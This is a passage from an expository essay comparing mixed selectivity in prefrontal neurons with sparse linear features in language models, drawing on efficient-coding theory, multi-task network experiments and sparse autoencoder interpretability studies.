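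A more general theory concerns variables that the brain does need. As we saw, a readout can get the same output from pure neurons or from a rotated, mixed version of them. But real neurons can't fire at negative rates, and *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that this breaks the symmetry between the rotated versions, so some need more spikes than others.

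The rotated pair of neurons from the mouse example shows why. The pure neurons had rates of 10 + 5a and 10 + 5b, where a and b are +1 or −1 for scent and fruit. The mixed neurons had rates of 10 + 4a + 3b and 10 − 3a + 4b. Suppose we lower the baseline of 10 as far as possible without making any rate negative. The pure neurons can have a baseline of 5, but the mixed neurons need at least 7, because 4a + 3b can be as low as −7.

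If energy is the average squared firing rate, each neuron uses its variance plus the square of its baseline. A pure neuron uses 25 + 25 = 50, and a mixed one uses 25 + 49 = 74. The mixed pair therefore uses 48 per cent more energy to carry the same information in the same geometry.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove the general version. Suppose that each neuron's rate is a baseline plus a weighted sum of independent variables, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −m to m. If C is the total variance of the population and every baseline is as low as possible, the energy is

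(1 + m²/σ²) × C + m² × [the sum of |M_jk| × |M_jl| over all neurons j and all ordered pairs of different variables k and l]

where M_jk is the weight of variable k in neuron j. The first term is the same however the variables are mixed. The second is zero only if no neuron has a nonzero weight for two variables. In the example, the two terms are 100 and 0 for the pure pair, and 100 and 48 for the mixed pair.

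The effect depends on firing rates that can't be negative. In networks that Whittington and colleagues trained, a penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not separate the variables. This matters for the sparse linear view because it means sparse activity doesn't necessarily produce neurons with single meanings.

### When mixing remains the cheaper code

Variables in the world are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when the cheapest code separates them. Let s be the list of variables and z the list of firing rates. The network minimises

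average of |z|² + λ × (|W_in|² + |W_out|²)

where z = W_in·s + b_in, s = W_out·z + b_out, and no rate in z is negative. The first equation produces the firing rates from the variables, and the second requires a linear readout to recover the variables perfectly. The constant λ sets the cost of strong connections relative to the cost of firing.

Measure each variable from its average, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from the average than its highest. For two variables, every neuron in the cheapest code follows a single variable if, for every pair of nonzero weights w1 and w2,

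(lowest value of w1·s1 + w2·s2)² + 2·w1·w2·(average of s1·s2) > (w1 × lowest s1)² + (w2 × lowest s2)²

If the inequality fails for even one pair of weights, some mixing is cheaper. The value of λ makes no difference.

The left side depends on how low a mixed neuron's input can go, and therefore on which combinations of extreme values occur. As an example, suppose that a dot appears one step to the left of, right of, above or below the centre of a screen, equally often in each place. The horizontal position s1 is −1, 1, 0 or 0, and the vertical position s2 is 0, 0, 1 or −1. Here are two pure neurons, and the mixed pair that results from rotating them by 45 degrees, with all baselines as low as possible:

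| Dot | Horizontal neuron | Vertical neuron | Mixed neuron 1 | Mixed neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| above | 5 | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
| below | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |

The pure pair uses an energy of 75, and the mixed pair uses 50. The dot is never at the far left and the bottom at once, so a neuron that adds the two positions needs only a low baseline. With w1 = w2 = 1, the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is 2, so the inequality does not hold.

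If the dot can also appear in the four corners, the sum of the positions can be −2, which makes the left side 4, and the condition holds. The pure pair now uses 87.5 and the mixed pair 137.5. The two positions are uncorrelated both with and without the corners, so correlation can't determine which pair is more efficient. If every combination of extreme values occurs, separate neurons are the most efficient code even when the variables are correlated.

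If the readout must be perfect, one very rare extreme combination could change which code is best. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, the best code ignored very rare combinations.

The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, a network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. With non-negative activity and a penalty on energy use, the hidden units represented the two variables separately when all combinations occurred. Removing combinations at the corners led to mixed units, but removing those along the diagonal did not.

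The theory may also explain conflicting results about grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In one experiment, their firing patterns warped towards rewarded places, while in another they kept a purely spatial code. In the first experiment, the rewards stayed in fixed places for the day, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. The second included periods with rewards in random places. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on a similar task and found that the networks kept position and reward separate until every room had its rewards in fixed places.

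*Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives conditions under which every optimal network contains the same neurons, differing only in their order. Where these conditions hold, single neurons would be a natural unit of description.

### Mixing that comes from a missing variable

Some neurons may appear mixed only because the experimenter doesn't know about the variable they encode. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, though every combination could occur. Each unit followed one object. But to someone who knew about only two of the objects, units that followed the third would have seemed to respond to both known objects, because the third object's position was correlated with theirs.

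A neuron can appear to have mixed selectivity even when the experimenter has measured all the variables, if the analysis ignores their correlations. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for analysing recordings of behaving animals, attributed about 40 per cent of apparent mixing in the hippocampus to correlations between behavioural variables. The problem is smaller in experiments like the one analysed in 2013, which systematically combined the objects and tasks. It should make us more careful with recordings of freely moving animals, whose position, speed and direction tend to change together.

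### Where the energy argument stops

The proofs cover only neurons whose rates are weighted sums of the variables. Whittington and colleagues originally stated their second theorem, about networks that have to reconstruct their input, without this restriction. In a correction, they give a counterexample with four neurons that each fire only when a sum or difference of two variables is positive. All four are mixed, and together they use half the energy of the best linear code.

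For the mouse's scent and fruit, their construction gives the conjunctive code described earlier, with one neuron for each of the four conditions. If the active neuron fires at √2, the energy is 2. In the pure code, two of the four neurons fire at a rate of 1, so its energy is also 2. A linear readout can recover scent and fruit from either code with connections of the same total strength. Energy therefore doesn't favour either code. But the conjunctive code resists noise in the way Johnston and colleagues described, so a little noise would make mixing the better choice.

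For nonlinear neurons, the case for separation rests on experiments with trained networks. In one, Whittington and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers to output a set of variables from inputs that were a nonlinear function of them. The early layers mixed the variables and the later layers gradually separated them. Whittington and colleagues suggest that something similar might happen in the brain. Mixed neurons suit an animal that has practised a few types of trial for months, because it can treat each type as a familiar case. Separate variables are more useful if the animal has to cope with new combinations of things it knows.

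On this account, the strong mixing in the 2013 recordings could partly reflect heavy practice on a small set of conditions. The XOR experiment complicates this, because long practice on very few conditions led to less mixing of irrelevant variables. The two results can be reconciled if the amount of mixing depends on how many distinctions the response requires, but this is a conjecture.

The theory of Dorrell and colleagues assumes more neurons than variables, so its condition doesn't apply to a layer in superposition, which has to store more features than it has neurons. Many artificial networks also lack the constraint that produces the result. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports pervasive mixing in networks with the tanh function, whose output can be negative, and in most transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It argues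 that such networks can still keep separate computations in separate subspaces, which are groups of directions that don't have to align with any unit.

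## What artificial networks show

Different pressures shape the cortex and a language model, so a language model could have a short list of meaningful directions even if the prefrontal cortex has none. We can judge how likely that is by comparing the pressures and looking at what researchers have found inside trained networks.

### What drives mixing in each

The last column of the table shows whether each difference makes a sparse linear description of a language model more or less likely than the prefrontal recordings alone would suggest.

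| | Prefrontal cortex | Language model | Sparse linear description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Spike counts vary between identical trials | Activations are essentially the same each time | more likely |
| Width | Far more neurons than task variables | Probably far more features than dimensions | more likely |
| Inputs | Every variable has a value on every trial | Most features are absent from most text | more likely |
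| Energy | Every spike has a cost | Training usually puts no price on activity | less likely |
| Sign | Rates can't be negative | Activations often are | no effect |
| Tasks | One or two per experiment | A great many | depends on the tasks |

A language model's activations hardly vary for the same input, so it doesn't need mixed selectivity to protect against noise, and weak interactions between features are enough for it to both generalise and compute XOR. However, superposition brings back some of the noise problem because overlapping features interfere with one another.

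A network's width limits how many combinations of variables it can represent independently. A layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 2,304 dimensions. A complete set of interactions among 11 binary variables needs 2,047 dimensions, and adding a twelfth variable would raise that to 4,095. A language model presumably represents far more than 11 variables, so it can't give every combination an independent direction the way the prefrontal neurons seemed to for 24 conditions. It could store more interactions by letting their directions overlap, but that works only if few of them are active at once.

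Mixed selectivity is also less useful to a language model because of its inputs. Two unrelated features that are each rare in text almost never appear together, so a separate response to the pair adds little. The monkeys, by contrast, saw every combination of objects and task many times.

The main difference that points the other way is energy use. In the networks that Wójcik and colleagues trained, random mixing persisted unless a penalty on firing removed it. A language model trained without such a penalty may represent many useless interactions between features. Linear readouts can recover the XOR of two unrelated features from some language models, though less reliably from others. The constraint on sign matters less here because efficiency theory uses it to predict which neurons mix, whereas the sparse linear view concerns directions in activation space.

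### Many tasks, few directions

The number of tasks a network performs can be used to support either side. According to the argument from mixing, a network with many tasks needs many interactions. But Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that many tasks can have the opposite effect.

A study began with five continuous variables, which can be thought of as properties of a berry, such as colour and shape. One network mixed these into a high-dimensional code in which units responded to particular combinations of their values and only about 4 per cent of units were active at a time. The code's participation ratio was about 190, compared with 5 for the variables themselves. A readout trained on one half of the space of berries did much worse on the other half.

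A second network received this scrambled code and learned yes/no tasks. Each task divided the five-dimensional space of berries with a flat boundary at a random angle. Johnston and Fusi then tested whether readouts of the second network's last hidden layer, trained on new tasks in one half of the space, generalised to the other half.

With one training task, the layer's activity collapsed onto a line. With eight, readouts were more than 90 per cent accurate in the half of the space they were not trained on. With nine, a linear readout could also predict the value of a variable in that half (r² above 0.8), although the network had been trained only on yes/no answers. When each task applied to only part of the space, both results required 14 tasks. Changing the width of the network or penalising its activity made little difference.

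Fifteen such tasks have 15 answers per berry, but all the answers depend on the same five variables. Johnston and Fusi show that the answers to P tasks about D variables have approximately min(P, D) dimensions, and that training strengthens a component of the network's activity that has the same number of dimensions. Once there are at least as many tasks as variables, the network can use one representation of the variables for all the tasks.

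This depends on the tasks having something in common. In another experiment, the researchers divided the range of each of the five variables into two or three parts, making 32 or 243 chambers, and randomly labeled each chamber yes or no. These tasks resemble the arbitrary classifications that the 2013 study counted. Their answers are barely correlated with each other, and networks trained only on such tasks did not recover the five variables. But networks trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks and more than 45 random ones still had strongly reusable directions, with smaller nonlinear components for the random tasks.

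So the need for flexibility doesn't by itself favour a code made mostly of interactions between variables. If a language model's many tasks share variables such as tense and topic, we should expect reusable directions for those variables, along with some interactions between them. This seems plausible for ordinary text, but the experiment can't establish it.

The experiment also leaves two parts of the strong feature hypothesis untested. The five variables were not sparse, because each had a value on every input. And because the task boundaries lay at random angles, the tasks did not favor the five original axes over any rotated set of five. The network therefore recovered a space that contains the variables without singling out a direction for each.

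Later theory suggests that sparsity could make it possible to identify individual variables. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt and colleagues combine two mathematical results. First, a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the underlying variables up to a linear transformation, if it reaches the best possible solution and loses no information about those variables. Second, if only a few variables are active at a time, sparse coding can undo that transformation and find the individual variables, though not their original order.

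A vision network illustrates the linearity. Its activations for a picture of an elephant and for a picture of a pink ball add up to roughly its activations for a picture of both. In the terms of the mouse example, the interaction is small. The agreement was statistically significant over ten examples, but it was measured by cosine similarity, which can stay high even when the interaction is sizeable. An interaction term 30 per cent as long as the sum, and at right angles to it, would still leave a cosine of 0.96.

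### What dictionaries find in language models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gave an early and detailed demonstration of sparse autoencoders on a language model. Their model had one layer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion samples of the model's activity. They closely studied one dictionary with 4,096 directions and judged its typical direction much easier to interpret than the neurons.

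They had also tried to build models without superposition by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings. To see why, suppose that a single on/off neuron has to help predict the next word, and that four equally common features, A to D, each call for a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixed neurons in a language model can therefore come from the way it learns to predict words, which has no obvious counterpart in the monkeys' task.

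Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Their results support the weak linear hypothesis. The strong hypothesis would require the set of directions to be complete and each direction to be meaningful on its own.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found features that a single direction can't represent. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the activations for the days of the week form a circle in the right order, as do those for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. A circle takes up two dimensions, but so would two unrelated features, so Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active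 together. Latitude and longitude could count as two independent features, whereas knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle of days narrows down the other, however the axes are rotated.

The circle is useful for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the day is at angle θ and the number of days to add corresponds to angle φ, the horizontal coordinate of the answer is

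cos(θ + φ) = cos θ · cos φ − sin θ · sin φ

Each term on the right multiplies a function of the day by a function of the number, so it is an interaction in the sense used for prefrontal neurons. The result is another point on the circle. Its two coordinates are easy to understand as a pair, but neither direction has a clear meaning by itself.

Engels and colleagues transplanted the circular part of the activity from one prompt to another in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. According to Shi and colleagues, this reproduced most of the effect of transplanting the whole layer. They also point out that GPT-2 has clean circles but answers only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clean circle doesn't prove that the model uses it. Another group produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, which leaves open whether the circle is the basic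 unit.

If the circles are basic, the strong feature hypothesis is wrong in its original form. Engels and colleagues propose a modest change, in which activity is still a sparse sum but some of its terms are small groups of directions.

Finding these groups is harder than finding single directions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains why. A dictionary could represent a curved shape with a few shared directions that act as coordinates, or with a separate direction for every point on it. In Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries did something in between, using many partly overlapping directions that each covered a region of the shape. For temperature, one direction responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Each direction's label is accurate but doesn't show that the directions belong to a single scale.

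Pressure for sparse activity can by itself lead a network to divide a continuous space of inputs into patches. Amil, Freire and Verschure trained autoencoders on images from virtual arenas as a model of the hippocampus in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024). When they added a penalty that made the units' activity sparse, most units responded in one or two places, and together they divided the space of images into patches. The patches did not appear without the penalty, although a linear readout could locate the viewer just as well.

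### Interactions, or a list of combinations

The most direct test of whether dictionaries miss interactions is to add interaction terms and see how much they help. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained a dictionary of 50,000 directions on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict what the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. One part of this model was a weighted sum of the feature values x_i. The other part had a term for every pair of features:

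the sum, over all pairs i and j, of x_i · x_j · v_i · v_j

where each feature i has a learned list of 300 numbers, v_i, and the lists multiply entry by entry. A pair contributes only when both of its features are active, just as ab in the mouse example depends on both scent and fruit.

The weighted sum and the pairs together reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4 per cent. The weighted sum accounted for 95.5 per cent of this improvement and the pairs for 4.5 per cent, or about 1 per cent of the original error. Claflin then trained the dictionary and both parts together, and measured how much the language model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced its real activations. Compared with an ordinary dictionary, the pairs alone improved this measure by 8.6 per cent, the weighted sum alone by 50.9 per cent, and both together by 51.9 per cent, only one percentage point more than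 the weighted sum alone.

Claflin puts more weight on an experiment with formal and emotional language. Changing one interaction feature affected the model's preference for different kinds of words, and the effect depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). But Claflin had picked this feature out of 7,500 because it was sensitive to the different kinds of text, so a result of this strength is weak evidence about interactions in general.

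The small contribution of the pairs shows, at least for one layer of one model, that a dictionary leaves few pairwise interactions between its features unaccounted for. This seems to favor the sparse linear view, but the network itself could still have many interactions, because the dictionary may include combinations as features. If it already has a direction for "formal and emotional", there is no interaction between the two left to find. Similarly, the dictionary with one atom for each of the monkeys' 24 conditions needs no interaction terms.

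Some dictionaries seem to contain such combinations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 directions of a first one. The second dictionary had only 2,304 directions, with about four active at a time, but it accounted for 55 per cent of the variance. This suggests that many of the original directions are combinations of simpler ones, though nobody tested whether the model uses the simpler ones. Shi and colleagues also cite a case in which a dictionary for a model doing addition had a separate entry for each sum, like a lookup table.

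We can't tell from either result whether the list comes from the network or the dictionary. Finding out would require varying two features independently, as neuroscientists do, and comparing the network's own interaction terms with the dictionary's entries.

### How far to trust a dictionary

A complete list of features should leave little activity unexplained. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted to dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

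unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of directions)^(−0.317)

By this formula, enlarging the dictionary from about 16,000 directions to a million reduces the unexplained share from 31 to 22 per cent, and no dictionary of this kind would reduce it below 18.6 per cent. That limit is an extrapolation, and better training methods might lower it.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines the part of the activations that these dictionaries fail to reconstruct. A linear function of the original activations can predict about half of this error, though the share ranges from 15 to 72 per cent across dictionaries. The rest stays roughly constant as dictionaries grow. New dictionaries trained on this remainder reconstruct it less well and find less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered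 features. Leaving it out still worsens the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

"Nonlinear" means something different for this remainder than it does for the interactions in prefrontal neurons. If a network stores an interaction along its own direction, a linear function of the activations can read it off, so an interaction missing from the dictionary would mostly belong to the predictable half. The unpredictable half could come partly from errors that the autoencoder introduces. The residual is therefore evidence against the claim that present dictionaries are complete, but it does not show whether a complete one exists.

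A second problem is that dictionaries differ from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 directions on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting weights. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activity, but that we shouldn't read it as a list of the features the model uses.

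How much dictionaries disagree varies a lot with the setting. Shi and colleagues mention two small GPT-2 dictionaries where 94 per cent of the directions in one had a close match in the other. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 directions on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries, but most directions reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none.

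Removing stable directions harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable directions to make up for their lower activity. Unstable directions also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of stable ones.

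Even the unstable directions may reflect something real. A classifier that learned to recognise them in one dictionary worked about as well on another, and the unstable directions in different dictionaries collectively spanned similar parts of the activation space. Two dictionaries could describe the same space and share no features. For example, in the space spanned by three perpendicular directions, a direction equally close to all three has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues require for a match. Johnston and Fusi's tasks left the same gap between recovering a space and recovering its axes, and the strong feature hypothesis requires the axes.

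The third problem is that a dictionary can look meaningful without having learned much. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with versions in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
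| Predicting when a direction is active from its description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These versions were not entirely random, since the remaining weights could adapt. In one of them, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36 per cent of its squared length could change. Even so, a convincing description of a direction is poor evidence that the dictionary has found one of the network's own units.

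Other tests do distinguish learned dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with frozen random directions did markedly worse when researchers used them to control how a model identifies the right name in a sentence. They also describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues on a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. A person read the descriptions of 67 relevant features and switched off the 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. Accuracy for the group the classifier served worst rose from 24 to 76 per cent, while switching off 55 random features changed nothing. The descriptions were therefore probably not illusory.

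Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, so the sparse linear view was true by construction. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four kinds of dictionary recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The dictionaries still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. When all features were equally common, the best kind recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the others recovered almost none.

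A dictionary can fail badly even when the hypothesis is true, so its failures in a language model don't show that the model lacks sparse linear features. A dictionary can also score well without finding the right features, so good scores are only weak evidence that the model has them.

### Sparse features in brain recordings

If the sparse linear view holds for brains too, directions in neural activity should be easier to interpret than single neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three sets of recordings from the visual system. The first contained responses to 1,379 images at 449 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The second came from 159 neurons in a macaque brain area that responds to faces, and the third consisted of brain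 scans of eight people.

They scored each direction by the similarity among the images that activated it most strongly, using an automatic measure they had checked against human judgements. In all three datasets, directions scored better than single neurons or, in the scans, small blocks of tissue. The directions also carried over better between people and between scanning sessions.

However, Klindt and colleagues found the directions by sorting images into clusters with k-means, which had worked better than a sparse autoencoder in their artificial network. Each image belongs to one cluster, so the method resembles a dictionary with only one active atom for each image. Any code in which similar images evoke similar activity would do well on this test, whether or not the activity is a sum of reusable parts. The researchers also found that directions had an advantage over neurons in untrained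 artificial networks.

A code that people find easier to interpret is not necessarily closer to the one the brain uses. Klindt and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which Murphy and colleagues (2012) compared sparse and dense codes for the meanings of words. People found the sparse code far easier to interpret, with a score of 92 per cent compared with 46, but the two codes predicted brain scans about equally well.

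The macaque recordings come from the visual cortex, so they don't show whether prefrontal activity has sparse features. Prefrontal recordings from a few dozen designed conditions can't show this either, because a dictionary can fit them with one feature per condition.

One might hope to avoid this problem by comparing brains with language models directly. Researchers often do this by showing both systems the same inputs and measuring whether the inputs that evoke similar activity in one also do so in the other. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that superposition can make such scores misleading. Suppose that two networks store the same n sparse features in m neurons each, using independent random directions. Their expected similarity is then approximately

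m ÷ (m + n + 1)

Two networks with 100 neurons and the same 1,000 features score only 0.09. The score can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order, because by the same calculation, two networks with 500 neurons that share only half of their 1,000 features score higher, at about 0.17.

Networks can score low without having lost information. When Liu and colleagues recovered the features with sparse autoencoders before comparing the networks, most of the agreement returned. In real vision and language models, recovered features also matched better than raw activations, as superposition predicts. Whether the same correction works for brain recordings is not yet known, so a low similarity score between prefrontal neurons and a language model could mean either that the two have different features or that they arrange the same features differently.
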